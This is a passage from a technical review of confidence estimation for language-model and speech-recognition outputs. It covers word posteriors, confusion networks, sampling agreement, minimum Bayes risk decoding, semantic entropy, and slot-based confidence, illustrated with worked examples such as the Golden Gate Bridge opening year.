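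Today's large language models also depend on the whole preceding text. "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in" and "It opened in" both end in "opened in", but the model may give "1937" a different probability after each. Once two alternatives differ, they never rejoin, so they form a tree instead of a lattice. In this tree, twenty positions with two options each lead to about a million separate endings, and the network has to process each branch separately. *Efficient Sequence Training of Attention Models using Approximative Recombination* (2021) states that with unlimited history, an exact merge "can never happen".

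Several researchers have merged paths anyway, as an approximation. The same paper merges partial transcripts whose last few tokens match, keeping the one with the highest score and adding the others' probability to it. *Less Is More* (2020) uses a similar method for another kind of end-to-end recogniser. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) extends the idea to written text, merging similar partial outputs that share an ending such as "has gone into". It treats the shared ending as a strong sign that the model would continue both in the same way, because checking this directly during the search is impractical.

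The approximation probably causes little error in speech recognition, where the recording largely determines the next word, but it is riskier for factual claims. For example, the partial answers "It opened in 1933, so it turned 50 in" and "It opened in 1937, so it turned 50 in" share their last several tokens, but the first should continue with "1983" and the second with "1987". Merging them would give their combined probability to one date.

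Without an exact lattice, the alternatives have to come from a list of the language model's complete outputs. An N-best list or beam search gives high-probability outputs, while random sampling draws outputs in proportion to their probability.

### Word confidence from a list

End-to-end speech recognisers have the same difficulty, since their predictions also depend on everything written so far. *Hystoc* (Beneš, Kocour and Burget, 2024) computes word posteriors from such a recogniser's N-best list. It splits each transcript into words and lines the transcripts up, starting with the best, so that competing words fall into the same slot. For each word in a slot, it adds up the probabilities of the transcripts that have that word there, then rescales the slot's totals to sum to 1.

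For example, suppose the transcripts are "ABC" with probability 0.7, "AB" with 0.2 and "AC" with 0.1. A then gets 1.0, B gets 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and C gets 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The remaining 0.1 in B's slot and 0.2 in C's slot are the probabilities that the slot contains no word. The method needs no rule for combining token probabilities within a word, because it uses only the scores of whole transcripts.

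On Spanish television recordings, the confidence scores of two of three end-to-end recognisers tracked the share of correct words reasonably well with ten transcripts, but not with three. The third was poorly calibrated even with ten. For a fourth recogniser, of the older type, scores from a list of 100 transcripts were somewhat worse than those from its full lattice, but flattening the scores removed most of the difference.

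Beneš and colleagues also used the scores to combine recognisers by letting them vote on each word. The better of two similar systems got 17.3% of words wrong alone. Voting with equal confidence in every word gave an error rate of 17.4%, while voting with the new scores gave 16.8%. Across the combinations they tried, the scores lowered the error rate by 0.2 to 1 percentage point.

### The share of samples that support a claim

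For a claim c and a prompt x, the counterpart of a word posterior is the total probability of all the outputs that support the claim:

P(c | x) = Σ p(y | x) × s(y, c), summed over every output y

The value of s(y, c) is 1 if output y supports the claim and 0 if it does not. Nobody can sum over every possible output, but random sampling makes this unnecessary. Each output turns up in proportion to its probability, so the share of samples that support the claim is an unbiased estimate of the sum:

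P(c | x) ≈ (1/N) × Σ s(yⱼ, c), summed over N samples

This is the agreement score that Abbasli and colleagues combine with the model's own verification. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it works even when a company's service returns only text. It also partly deals with the inherited errors described in the previous section. Each sample starts again from the prompt, so a claim that follows from an early mistake loses support if most samples don't make that mistake. If every sample makes it, the false claim gets full support.

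The estimate is noisy with few samples. In the running example, the model gives 0.85 of its probability to answers with the year 1937. With ten samples, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 10), or about 0.11. About one time in five, all ten samples will have 1937 and the score will be 1.0. With 100 samples, the standard error falls to 0.036, but generating them takes ten times as much compute.

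*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) examines how many samples are enough, using questions about medical images. It ran small models 100 times on each question and larger ones 20 times, then simulated smaller numbers of samples. Calibration and discrimination both improved steadily with more samples. Ten to twenty samples were enough for stable estimates of calibration, and going up to 100 added little.

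### Choosing an answer with the same sum

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a closely related sum to choose an output. It takes a set of samples and picks the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them:

ŷ = the candidate y with the highest (1/N) × Σ u(y, yⱼ)

The function u measures how similar two outputs are. If it counts matching words, the method picks "BY DOING FINE" from the ten transcripts of "I'm doing fine". The 300-best method of Mangu and colleagues also works this way, but it weights each transcript by its probability because a list, unlike a random sample, does not repeat more likely transcripts.

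Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* that majority voting is the special case in which u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they do not. If eight of ten samples give 1937 and two give 1933, the method picks 1937, whose average u is 0.8, the share of samples that support it. The same calculation therefore chooses the answer and provides its confidence score. For free text, where answers rarely match exactly, u can measure the degree of similarity instead.

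Speech recognition used this method long before chatbots did. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) traces it to work by Goel and Byrne in 2000 and tests a version that chooses among randomly sampled transcripts on modern recognisers. With a beam search of width 20, the largest model of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, got 3.6% of the words wrong on clean audiobooks. Choosing among four samples cut this to 3.1%, and choosing among sixteen cut it to 2.9%. Using up to 64 samples brought no further gain.

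The method did not always help. On the same clean audiobooks, a smaller recogniser got 4.7% of words wrong when choosing among eight samples, against 4.2% with a beam search of width 20. On meeting recordings with added noise, choosing among 64 samples raised Whisper's word error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 64 samples need about 4,000. Jinnai warns that the chosen output is only the centre of what the model tends to produce, so it keeps any systematic bias in the model. A confidence score based on agreement keeps that bias too.

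### Beams against random samples

Random samples of short answers contain many repeats. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30% to 50% of the samples were duplicates when the answers were two to four tokens long. Sampling estimates an output's probability by counting how often it appears, but these repeats are unnecessary when the model's probability for each output is available. Beam search produces distinct outputs, which can be weighted by their probabilities instead.

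In the running example, a beam of four would find answers with probabilities 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the first three give 1937. The weighted share for 1937 is 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89, which is always 0.04 too high because the beam leaves out the remaining answers. Estimates from four random samples are right on average, but their standard error is 0.18, so a single estimate is usually further off than the beam's.

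Fadeeva and colleagues prove a general version of this. The beam has the smaller expected squared error when

(1 − m) × |μ_in − μ_out| < σ / √M

where m is the total probability of the M outputs in the beam. The two μ values are the average disagreement with the model's answer inside and outside the beam, and σ is the standard deviation of that disagreement. The left side is the beam's fixed error and the right side is the typical error of M random samples. In the worst case, a beam of ten is certain to win if it holds more than 84% of the probability. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, this was true of only 22.7% of trivia questions, but a beam can still win when its outputs resemble those it leaves out.

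They compared beam search with random sampling, using ten candidates each, on six sets of short questions. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score is no better than chance at deciding which answers to reject and 1 if it is as good as possible. Beams matched or beat random samples in all 30 combinations of model and scoring method. Using beams instead of samples raised the ratio for the simplest score from 0.505 to 0.543 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for Qwen 3 8B. Many of the gains were no larger than the margins of error.

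The advantage disappeared when answers reached about seven tokens. Longer answers repeat less often across samples, and a beam of ten covers less of their total probability. For paragraph-length answers, the outputs in a beam also tend to differ by only a word or two, so they would be little help in judging whether a date could have come out differently. Random samples are more practical for long answers, and they are the only option when a service doesn't provide probabilities.

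### Claim scores for long answers

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested the share of supporting samples as a confidence score for claims in long answers. They asked five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write 500 biographies and 400 texts about science and geography. A language model split each answer into about 25 claims. The model under test then answered the same prompt ten more times, and a separate model estimated how likely each new answer was to imply each claim. The average of these ten estimates was the claim's confidence score. A language model checked the claims against Wikipedia to determine which were true.

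The AUROC was between 72 and 79 on the biographies and between 67 and 72 on science and geography. The scores worked less well as probabilities, differing from the true success rate by an average of 0.10 to 0.15 on the biographies. Still, removing the least confident half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%.

The average of the claim scores also predicted the accuracy of a whole biography better than the length-normalised probability of its text did. The average's correlation with accuracy was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.03 and 0.47 for the length-normalised probability.

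With long answers, unlike short ones, a scoring method must also handle samples that never mention the claim. A second biography may leave out a person's birthplace without contradicting the first. Bouchard and colleagues tried counting an omission as a lack of support, leaving it out of the calculation, and counting it as agreement. Counting it as a lack of support gave the highest AUROC for every model on both sets of questions. For GPT-4o mini's biographies, the three options scored 77, 73 and 69. The first option probably did best because facts a model mentions every time are more often right than facts it mentions once. The score therefore partly measures how prominent a fact is, so true but obscure details tend to get low scores.

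Five samples were nearly as good as ten. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by about 5 to 7 points, and samples beyond five usually added less than 1 point. Five samples is fewer than the ten to twenty recommended in the medical study, probably because ranking claims takes less precision than estimating calibrated probabilities.

Other recent results are weaker. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports an AUROC of 62.5 for claim scores from one model sampled three times. With GPT-4o on trivia, Abbasli and colleagues got 62.3 from agreement between samples alone and 76.5 from the length-normalised probability of the answer. So agreement between samples does not always beat a model's own probabilities, especially for short answers.

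More elaborate ways of using samples took more computation and improved results only slightly. One pools the claims from all the answers and scores each claim by its position in a network that links claims to the answers that support them. Another turns each claim into a question and asks the model the question several times. The table gives the approximate computation needed to check one biography with 25 claims, calculated from Bouchard and colleagues' formulas.

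| Method | Extra texts to generate | Comparisons | AUROC on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that support the claim | 11 | 250 | 72–79 |
| Network of claims and answers | 31 | 750 | 73–80 |
| Separate questions for each claim | 176 | 125 | 62–65 |

Asking separate questions worked poorly, partly because many claims cannot be turned into a question with one right answer. For example, one biography contained the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. Ryan is also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so the model can give a different correct answer each time it is asked "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?"

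## Deciding which alternatives say the same thing

Before adding up the probabilities of alternatives, we have to decide which ones count as the same. Wessel and colleagues showed in 2001 that using the posterior probability of a single lattice edge as a word's confidence barely beat labelling every word as correct. A lattice usually contains many copies of the same word with slightly different start and end times, so each copy has only part of the word's probability, which is known as the segmentation problem.

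### One word with several start times

Suppose a lattice contains four copies of "thirty", with invented figures. Times are in frames of a hundredth of a second.

| Copy | Start | End | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 0.40 |
| B | 54 | 82 | 0.25 |
| C | 68 | 90 | 0.10 |
| D | 38 | 52 | 0.05 |

Rival words such as "dirty" have the other 0.20. If copy A is the one in the transcript, its own posterior gives the word a confidence of only 0.40. Wessel and colleagues tried three rules for adding the other copies:

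- **Overlapping times:** add every copy that shares any time with A. All four do, so the confidence is 0.80.
- **Median frame:** add the copies that cover the middle of A, which is frame 65. Only A and B do, so the confidence is 0.65.
- **Best frame:** for each frame of A, add the copies that cover it, and keep the highest total. A, B and C all cover frames 68 to 80, so the confidence is 0.75.

The overlap rule can count the same transcript twice. If a speaker says "no, no", a long copy of "no" from one transcript may overlap both words of another, and the total can exceed 1. The other two rules avoid this because a transcript has only one word at any frame. All three rules did far better than using the single edge alone, and the differences among them were small by comparison.

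### Building a confusion network

The time rules give a word's posterior but don't identify the alternatives to that word. A confusion network provides both. Building one is difficult because a lattice only partly orders its words. If a path runs through "be" and then "me", "me" comes after "be". If no path contains both, they may be alternatives for the same position. Mangu and colleagues turn this partial order into a single sequence of positions in five steps.

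1. **Pruning.** The method drops every edge with a posterior below 0.001. Otherwise a single, wildly improbable path with "be" before "me" would stop the two from ever competing for one position.
2. **Initial classes.** It groups edges that have the same word, the same start time and the same end time.
3. **Merging the same word.** It looks for two groups with the same word, neither of which has to come before the other. It scores each pair by the time they share, divided by the sum of their durations and multiplied by both posteriors. Copies A and B share 26 frames and last 30 and 28, so their score is 26/58 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.045. A and C score only 0.009. The method merges the best pair, updates the scores and repeats.
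4. **Merging competing words.** It does the same with groups of different words, but scores them by how alike they sound instead of by shared time. "Thirty" and "dirty" end up in one position this way. The merging stops when all the groups form a single row. Mangu and colleagues prove that it always can, because merging two unordered groups never contradicts the order of the lattice.
5. **The empty word.** If the posteriors in a position add up to less than 1, the remainder goes to an empty word, which means that nothing was said there.

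The merging is greedy, so an early mistake can rule out a correct merge later. Mangu and colleagues often saw this with words such as "be", "been" and "thin". If the method merges "been" with "thin", "be" ends up in a separate position, even though "be" and "been" are the real alternatives. Each position then leaves a large share of the probability to the empty word, which can win both. The network outputs neither "be" nor "been", although nearly all the transcripts had one or the other. When the group removed the posteriors from the similarity scores, deleted words rose from 1,837 to 2,165 on the first set of telephone conversations, and the word error rate rose from 37.3% to 37.6%.

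Time information and the sound comparison mattered less. Without any time information, the error rate rose by only about 0.15 points, and estimating times from the number of speech sounds in each word brought it back to the original figure. Removing the sound comparison changed nothing when the lattice had times, but raised the error rate by about 0.2 points when it didn't. So the method depends mostly on the order of the lattice and the posteriors, and otherwise needs only a rough clue about which words match.

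The finished network helps show which words to trust. A quarter of the positions had only one candidate, which was right 97% of the time. Another quarter had two, and the more probable one was right 90% of the time. But when the top two had close scores, picking the higher one was hardly better than picking at random. Mangu and colleagues also warn that the posteriors tend to be too high, because the lattice covers only some of the possible transcripts. They cite a 2000 comparison by Evermann and Woodland in which confusion networks and time-based merging gave about equally good confidence scores.

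### Translation has no clock

All of these methods rely on the recording, because every transcript must follow its order. If two transcripts have "thirty" at the same moment in the recording, both copies represent the same spoken word. Machine translation has no such shared order, because different translations of a sentence can put the same word in different places.

Ueffing, Macherey and Ney applied word posteriors to translation in *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation* (2003). Their example is the German question "was hast du gesagt?", for which a system might propose four translations: "what did you say?", "what have you said?", "what did you just say?" and "what you did say." Scoring the question mark in the first translation requires deciding which of the others contain the same question mark. If words are matched by their position in the English sentence, only the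 second does, because "just" pushes the question mark in the third from fifth place to sixth. If they are matched by the German token they translate, the third does too. If the four translations had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the question mark's posterior would be 0.7 by English position and 0.9 by German token.

They tested these definitions on twelve translation directions, six for conversations about travel and appointments and six for technical manuals. The source-word rule had a lower confidence error rate than the English-position rule in ten of the twelve. For French manuals translated into English, labelling every word as correct gave an error rate of 32.3%. The English-position rule reduced it to 28.9% and the source-word rule to 26.3%.

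A third definition used the Levenshtein alignment, which matches two sentences word by word with as few insertions, deletions and substitutions as possible. A word can therefore still match when extra words before it shift its position. On lists of the 1,000 best translations, this definition hardly helped, changing the error rate by at most 0.1 points in ten of the twelve translation directions. A much cruder score, which used the same alignment but replaced each translation's probability with its rank in the list, did better in eleven directions and tied in the other.

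By 2007 Ueffing and Ney were also rescaling the probability of the whole sentence, and the alignment rule had become one of their best. This suggests that the earlier problem was the probabilities rather than the alignment. But the translation system had also changed, so rescaling may not explain all of the improvement.

The later paper, Ueffing and Ney's *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (2007), compares a wider set of definitions. One sums over a window of neighbouring positions. The count rule uses the probability that the sentence contains the word a given number of times, regardless of position, so a second "the" can score lower than the first. A phrase-based rule looks up every phrase of the source sentence in the system's bilingual phrase table and adds up the scores of the English phrases that contain the word, without using the alternative translations.

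The table gives the AUROC for French manuals translated into English. The criterion for a correct word was either that it lined up with the same word in a human translation or that it appeared anywhere in that translation.

| Rule for "the same word" | Correct if lined up | Correct if anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Within three positions | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| Levenshtein alignment | 72.6 | 74.8 |
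| Same count | 71.6 | 76.5 |
| Phrase table, no position | 74.4 | 73.7 |

The rule that required words to be in the same position was clearly the worst. Among the others, the best choice depended on what counted as correct. On speeches from the European Parliament, the alignment rule scored 75.4 when words had to line up, against 71.4 for the count rule. When a word could appear anywhere, the count rule scored 78.3 and the alignment rule 74.2. Ueffing and Ney expected this because they had derived each rule from the matching error measure. The rule for comparing claims should also fit what counts as correct, so two outputs should count as the same only if the same facts would make both of them true.

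The phrase-table rule works on the output of any translation system, even one that gives no probabilities. In *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation using Phrase-Based Translation Models* (2005), Ueffing and Ney found that it made up to 7.8% fewer errors than the best earlier measure on two of their language pairs. But its accuracy depends on how well the phrase table covers the subject. On the parliamentary speeches, which range over almost any topic, it scored only 67.5 when words had to line up, about eight points behind the alignment rule.

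### One year in three wordings

In generated claims, both the words and their order can vary while the fact stays the same. Suppose a model asked about the Golden Gate Bridge gives its possible answers these invented probabilities:

| Output | Probability | Year |
|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1936" | 0.35 | 1936 |
| "opened in 1937" | 0.30 | 1937 |
| "has been open since 1937" | 0.20 | 1937 |
| "opened to traffic in 1937" | 0.15 | 1937 |

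The most probable string gives the wrong year, although the strings that give 1937 have a total probability of 0.65. A system that reports the most probable string will therefore tell the user 1936, just as the recogniser transcribed "I'm doing fine" as "I do inside".

The rules from translation solve part of this problem. Matching by position compares the third word of each output and gives 1936 a score of 0.35 and 1937 only 0.30. Levenshtein alignment and counting both match "1937" across all three of its wordings and give it 0.65. They succeed because the answer is a single word that all three wordings include. They would not count "opened a year after the Bay Bridge" toward 1937, even though the Bay Bridge opened in 1936. They would wrongly count "was still under construction in 1937". Handling such cases requires a test of meaning.

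### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed such a test in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) log P(Cₖ)

P(Cₖ) is the total probability of the answers in group k, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups sum to 1. When a service does not provide probabilities, P(Cₖ) is instead the share of samples in group k.

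In the bridge example, the entropy of the four strings is 1.93 bits. Grouping the three wordings of 1937 reduces it to 0.93 bits, because roughly half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. If every answer gave the same year, the entropy after grouping would be zero.

Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so it is the same whether the model answers 1936 or 1937. Confidence in one claim requires the probability of its group, which is 0.35 for 1936 and 0.65 for 1937. The entropy and the group probabilities both depend on the grouping, so errors in the grouping affect both.

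The usual method merges answers using an entailment model, a network trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other when read together with the question. The method takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the existing groups, and starts a new group when none matches.

Two-way entailment can separate answers that agree on the year. "Has been open since 1937" implies that the bridge opened in 1937, but "opened in 1937" does not imply that it has stayed open. "Opened to traffic" is more specific than "opened", since a bridge can admit pedestrians first, as the Golden Gate Bridge did by a day. A strict entailment model could therefore put the three wordings into separate groups, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The group for 1936 would again be the largest, because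 the probability of the right answer is split, as happens with "be" and "been" in a badly merged confusion network.

Scoring a single claim takes a less strict test than dividing answers into groups, because an output only has to imply the claim, whereas answers in the same group have to be equivalent. An output supports "the bridge opened in 1937" if it implies that claim, whatever else it adds. The share-of-samples score that Bouchard and colleagues tested on long answers uses this one-way test.

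### Where the merging rules go wrong

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured these errors by building sets of 1,000 pairs of answers whose relation they knew and running the standard comparison tools on them. They tested entailment models as well as embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The embeddings came either from a separate sentence encoder or from inside the language model that wrote the answers.

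| Comparison tool | Pairs tested | Same answer? | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Two correct answers of very different length | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A full sentence and the bare name | Yes | 0.27 |
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
| Language model's internal states | Contradictory answers with the same ending | No | 0.87 |

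The two kinds of tool tend to err in opposite directions. Entailment models separate answers that agree, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", which makes a model look less certain than it is. Embeddings mostly capture the topic, so "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" have similar embeddings. In the bridge example, an embedding rule that merged 1936 with 1937 would show complete agreement. These similarities are not probabilities, and a carefully chosen cut-off might still separate some of the pairs, but it is hard to set one when contradictory answers have a similarity of 0.91.

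Hoche and colleagues addressed this problem by training an encoder to judge whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same questions repeatedly, and a larger model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They treated two correct answers to a question as having the same meaning, and a correct and an incorrect answer as having different meanings. They trained the encoder until an answer was more similar to its match than to its mismatch by at least 0.2. The encoder also reads the question so it can tell which part of the answer matters.

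They then put the new comparison into existing uncertainty methods, changing nothing else, and tested the modified methods on six other models, three of which answered questions about images. Each model answered three sets of questions, with 20 samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Original comparison | Trained comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, using probabilities | 61.0 | 72.6 |
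| Semantic entropy, using counts | 61.2 | 72.4 |
| Kernel language entropy | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| Entropy of embedding similarities | 67.9 | 75.9 |

The last two methods use degrees of similarity without sorting answers into groups, which probably explains why poor comparisons hurt them less. Averaging the token entropies of a single answer, which needs no extra samples, scored 64.0. Semantic entropy with the standard entailment model did worse than that, so the extra samples were worthwhile only with the better merging rule.

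The gain varied a lot. On the TriviaQA questions, the ranking score of semantic entropy rose from 57.7 to 84.0, but on a set of deliberately difficult image questions it rose only from 63.7 to 66.6. Better ranking did not always bring better calibration. After the same rescaling on separate data, the calibration error of semantic entropy fell on all six question sets, but that of kernel language entropy rose slightly on four of them.

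The choice of training examples mattered more than the encoder. Six different starting encoders gave averages within 0.9 points of one another. Training only on matching answers gave 65.0, below the untrained encoder's 67.9. Adding mismatches from other questions gave 70.5, and using wrong answers to the same question gave 75.9. A wrong answer to the same question usually shares the topic and much of the wording, so the encoder has to learn which words express the fact. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered the average by 1.7 points.

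The trained comparison is also faster. An entailment model needs up to 380 runs to compare 20 answers in both directions, while the encoder needs 20, one per answer. Hoche and colleagues report that the trained comparison takes about 0.03 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 seconds for the entailment model.

Training on correctness might teach the encoder to recognise true answers instead of matching ones. Hoche and colleagues report evidence against this from one question, where the encoder gave two phrasings of "Paris" a similarity of 0.975 and two phrasings of "Madrid" 0.980, so a repeated mistake still counted as agreement. The training data also rely on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for any question with several right answers.

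### Answers as labels, sets and graphs

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each output into a simple structure that suits the task, such as a label, a set or a graph, instead of comparing sentences. They then add up the probability of the outputs that give the same structure. If the structure for the bridge question is a year, "opened in 1936" becomes 1936 and the other three outputs become 1937, which gets a probability of 0.65. In practice, each sum is again the share of samples that give that structure.

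Sets handle questions with several right answers. Suppose that 20 samples answer the question "Which oceans border the USA?", and that 18 of them include the Pacific, 13 the Atlantic and 6 the Arctic. The shares are 0.90, 0.65 and 0.30. The set with the fewest expected errors includes every ocean whose share is at least one half, so it is the Pacific and the Atlantic. The expected number of errors is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.75, and this sum serves as the uncertainty score. (The model would still be wrong, since the Arctic Ocean borders Alaska.)

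A confusion network also produces a transcript by choosing the most probable option for each item, and it can leave an item out by choosing the empty word. In both cases the result can differ from every individual output. If three samples answer "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian", no ocean reaches a probability of one half, so the best answer is the empty set and the system in effect declines to answer.

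For summaries, Tomov and colleagues use a graph of relations, such as Paris "is capital of" France. Each relation works much like a claim, and its confidence is the share of samples that contain it.

The tests covered four open models, with 20 samples each. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the table shows the average number of items wrongly included or left out.

| Task | Beam search | Best single sample | Combined answer |
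|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several answers | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Relations in news summaries | 2.051 | 1.846 | 1.597 |

The "best single sample" is the one that ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding selects. On trivia questions with one answer, the combined answer was wrong 41.6% of the time, barely better than beam search at 41.7%. The improvements were largest when the samples disagreed most.

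The expected error, used as an uncertainty score, predicted the quality of answers better than semantic entropy and several other methods on four of the five kinds of structure. It was competitive on the fifth, single answers, which the other methods were designed for. Semantic entropy treats any two groups as equally different, but the expected error accounts for how far apart they are, so a set with one ocean missing counts as a smaller mistake than a set with every ocean wrong.

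The conversion replaces the merging rule and can fail in similar ways. Tomov and colleagues use ordinary programs and other language models to do the conversion, and found this reliable on their tasks. Someone also has to choose how detailed the structure should be. "27 May 1937" and "28 May 1937" agree if the structure is a year but conflict if it is a full date. Free-form answers about several subjects have no obvious structure to convert to.

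### Merging tokens within one output

Sampling 20 answers takes 20 times the computation of writing one. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, recover some of the scattered probability from a single output. They group the tokens in the model's vocabulary in advance by the similarity of their embeddings. When the model writes a token, they add up the probabilities of all the tokens in its group. They also add the probability of any token that matches the beginning of the model's text from that point on, so "tele" counts towards "television". The confidence score is the product of these totals over the whole answer.

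Suppose that at one position "television" has a probability of 0.45, "TV" has 0.30 and "tele" has 0.05. The plain score for "television" is 0.45, and the merged score is 0.80, the sum of all three.

Cao and colleagues compared this method with the plain product of token probabilities for six open models on three sets of short questions. The AUROC rose by 1.1 to 5.7 points across all 18 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B, it went from 74.3 to 77.7 on questions people had typed into Google, and from 86.1 to 88.2 on trivia. Grouping by embeddings accounted for most of the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B on the Google questions, embeddings alone raised the score from 77.0 to 82.6, while matching beginnings alone raised it to 77.7. The whole method performed about as well as the best sampling methods and added 98% less computing time than another single-output method that runs an entailment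 model.

The scores still need calibrating, and the method requires access to the model's probabilities and embeddings, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. The method also groups words without considering context, so it can combine words that match in one sense and differ in another. Numbers are a particular risk in factual claims, because the method would treat "36" and "37" as equivalent if their embeddings were close enough to put them in one group.

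It can also merge only alternatives that occupy the same position. "First opened in 1937" gives the same year as "opened in 1937", but "first" is not a synonym of "opened", so their probabilities stay separate.

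## Scoring the words that carry the claim

Merging alternatives gives each word a fairer probability, but a score for a whole sentence still mixes the words that matter with the words that don't. *Improving Rejection with Semantic Slot-Based Confidence Scores* (Chang, 1999) gives the example of a telephone travel line that expects requests such as "I would like to buy two tickets to Austin". If a caller says "I would like to buy two tickets to Titanic" and "Titanic" is missing from the vocabulary, the recogniser has to write another word in its place. It will probably get the rest of the sentence right, so the whole sentence can score well enough for the system to accept it, much as averaging hid the doubtful year in the Golden Gate Bridge sentence.

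### Slot confidence

Chang, then at the speech company Nuance, gave each piece of information its own score. The method depends on a grammar that a developer writes in advance. The grammar lists the requests the system can handle and the slots they fill. A slot is a piece of information the system needs, such as a destination or a date.

1. The recogniser turns the speech into words and gives each word a score from 0 to 100, based on how much better the sounds fit that word than they fit a general model of speech.
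2. A parser matches the words to the grammar and finds which slots they fill.
3. The system groups the words that contribute to each slot and marks the essential ones.
4. The average score of all the words in the group is the slot confidence.
5. The average score of the essential words alone is a separate number, the necessary slot confidence.

Chang's example is "Yahoo May eighty five", a request for the price of a stock option, which is a contract to buy or sell shares at a set price. The words score 68, 55, 53 and 49, so the stock slot gets 68, the month slot 55 and the price slot 51, the average of 53 and 49. The necessary slot confidence leaves out optional words. "Corp" is optional because "Microsoft" and "Microsoft Corp" fill the stock slot with the same value. If "Microsoft" scored 80 and "Corp" scored 30, the slot confidence would be 55 and the necessary slot confidence 80.

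Chang tested slot scores on a service that gave out share and option prices. Callers had to choose between the two from a menu, because a single grammar for both made the recogniser mistake some company names for option requests. Option requests tend to include a month or one of the words "call" and "put". Chang's system therefore rejected a supposed option request if its month slot or call-or-put slot scored below 40. Like the existing system, it rejected any request with an overall score below 30.

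The recogniser misclassified 61 of 3,348 share-price requests as option requests. Using the overall score to reject errors removed 13 of them, and using the slot scores removed 36 of the remaining 48, a 75% cut that left 12. Chang's summary gives a fall from 49 to 13, which doesn't quite match these counts. In one case the caller said "Applied Magnetics" and the recogniser output "applied May ninety", with word scores of 84, 25 and 45. The average is 51, but the month slot scored only 25.

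On 1,700 genuine option requests the new rule made little difference, since it rejected 14 correct results and 16 incorrect ones. Chang chose those two slots because few words can fill them, which makes their scores more consistent. Most facts in generated text are more like the company slot, which had more than 10,000 possible values.

### Passing the scores on to language understanding

In *Recognition Confidence Scoring for Use in Speech Understanding Systems*, Hazen, Burianek and colleagues (2000) used confidence scores to change how JUPITER, a telephone weather service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), interpreted requests. JUPITER's speech recogniser got 19.1% of the words wrong on 2,388 test utterances.

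The system first scores the whole utterance and doesn't interpret it if the score is too low. This rule rejected 13% of the test utterances. In the rejected utterances, the recogniser had made more errors than there were words, while in the rest it got 14% of the words wrong.

The system then scores each word in the utterances it accepts and treats any word that scores below zero as unreliable. One caller asked for the forecast for Paramus Park, New Jersey. "Paramus" was not in the vocabulary, so the recogniser wrote "Paris Park". It gave "forecast" 6.88 and "park" 4.41, but "Paris" got −0.03. Its next guesses, "Hyannis", "Venice" and "France", scored lower.

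Hazen and colleagues tried two ways of handling such words. Hard rejection replaces the word with a marker that means "unreliable word". Optional rejection keeps both the word and the marker, and the parser chooses whichever gives the better overall interpretation. They also changed the grammar so that the marker could stand for an unknown city wherever a city name was almost certain. In the Paramus case, the system could then reply that the city might not be in its vocabulary and list the places in New Jersey that were.

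To measure understanding, they reduced each request to pairs such as "city: Boston" and counted wrong values, extra pairs and missing pairs, as percentages.

| System | Wrong value | Extra | Missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 20.2 | 6.4 | 28.5 |
| New word scores, no rejection | 2.1 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 26.3 |
| Utterance rejection added | 1.8 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Optional word rejection added | 1.3 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 18.7 |
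| Hard word rejection instead | 1.0 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 18.6 |

The total fell by 34.7%, which the paper's abstract gives as "over 35%". Nearly all of the gain came from a drop in extra pairs, meaning things the caller had never said. Missing pairs became more common, because rejecting doubtful words also removes some correct ones. The two kinds of word rejection gave almost the same total, so the choice between them depends on whether an invented concept does more harm than a missing one. Over all utterances, the word scores cut wrong decisions about which words to accept by 49% for place names, compared with 38% for all words.

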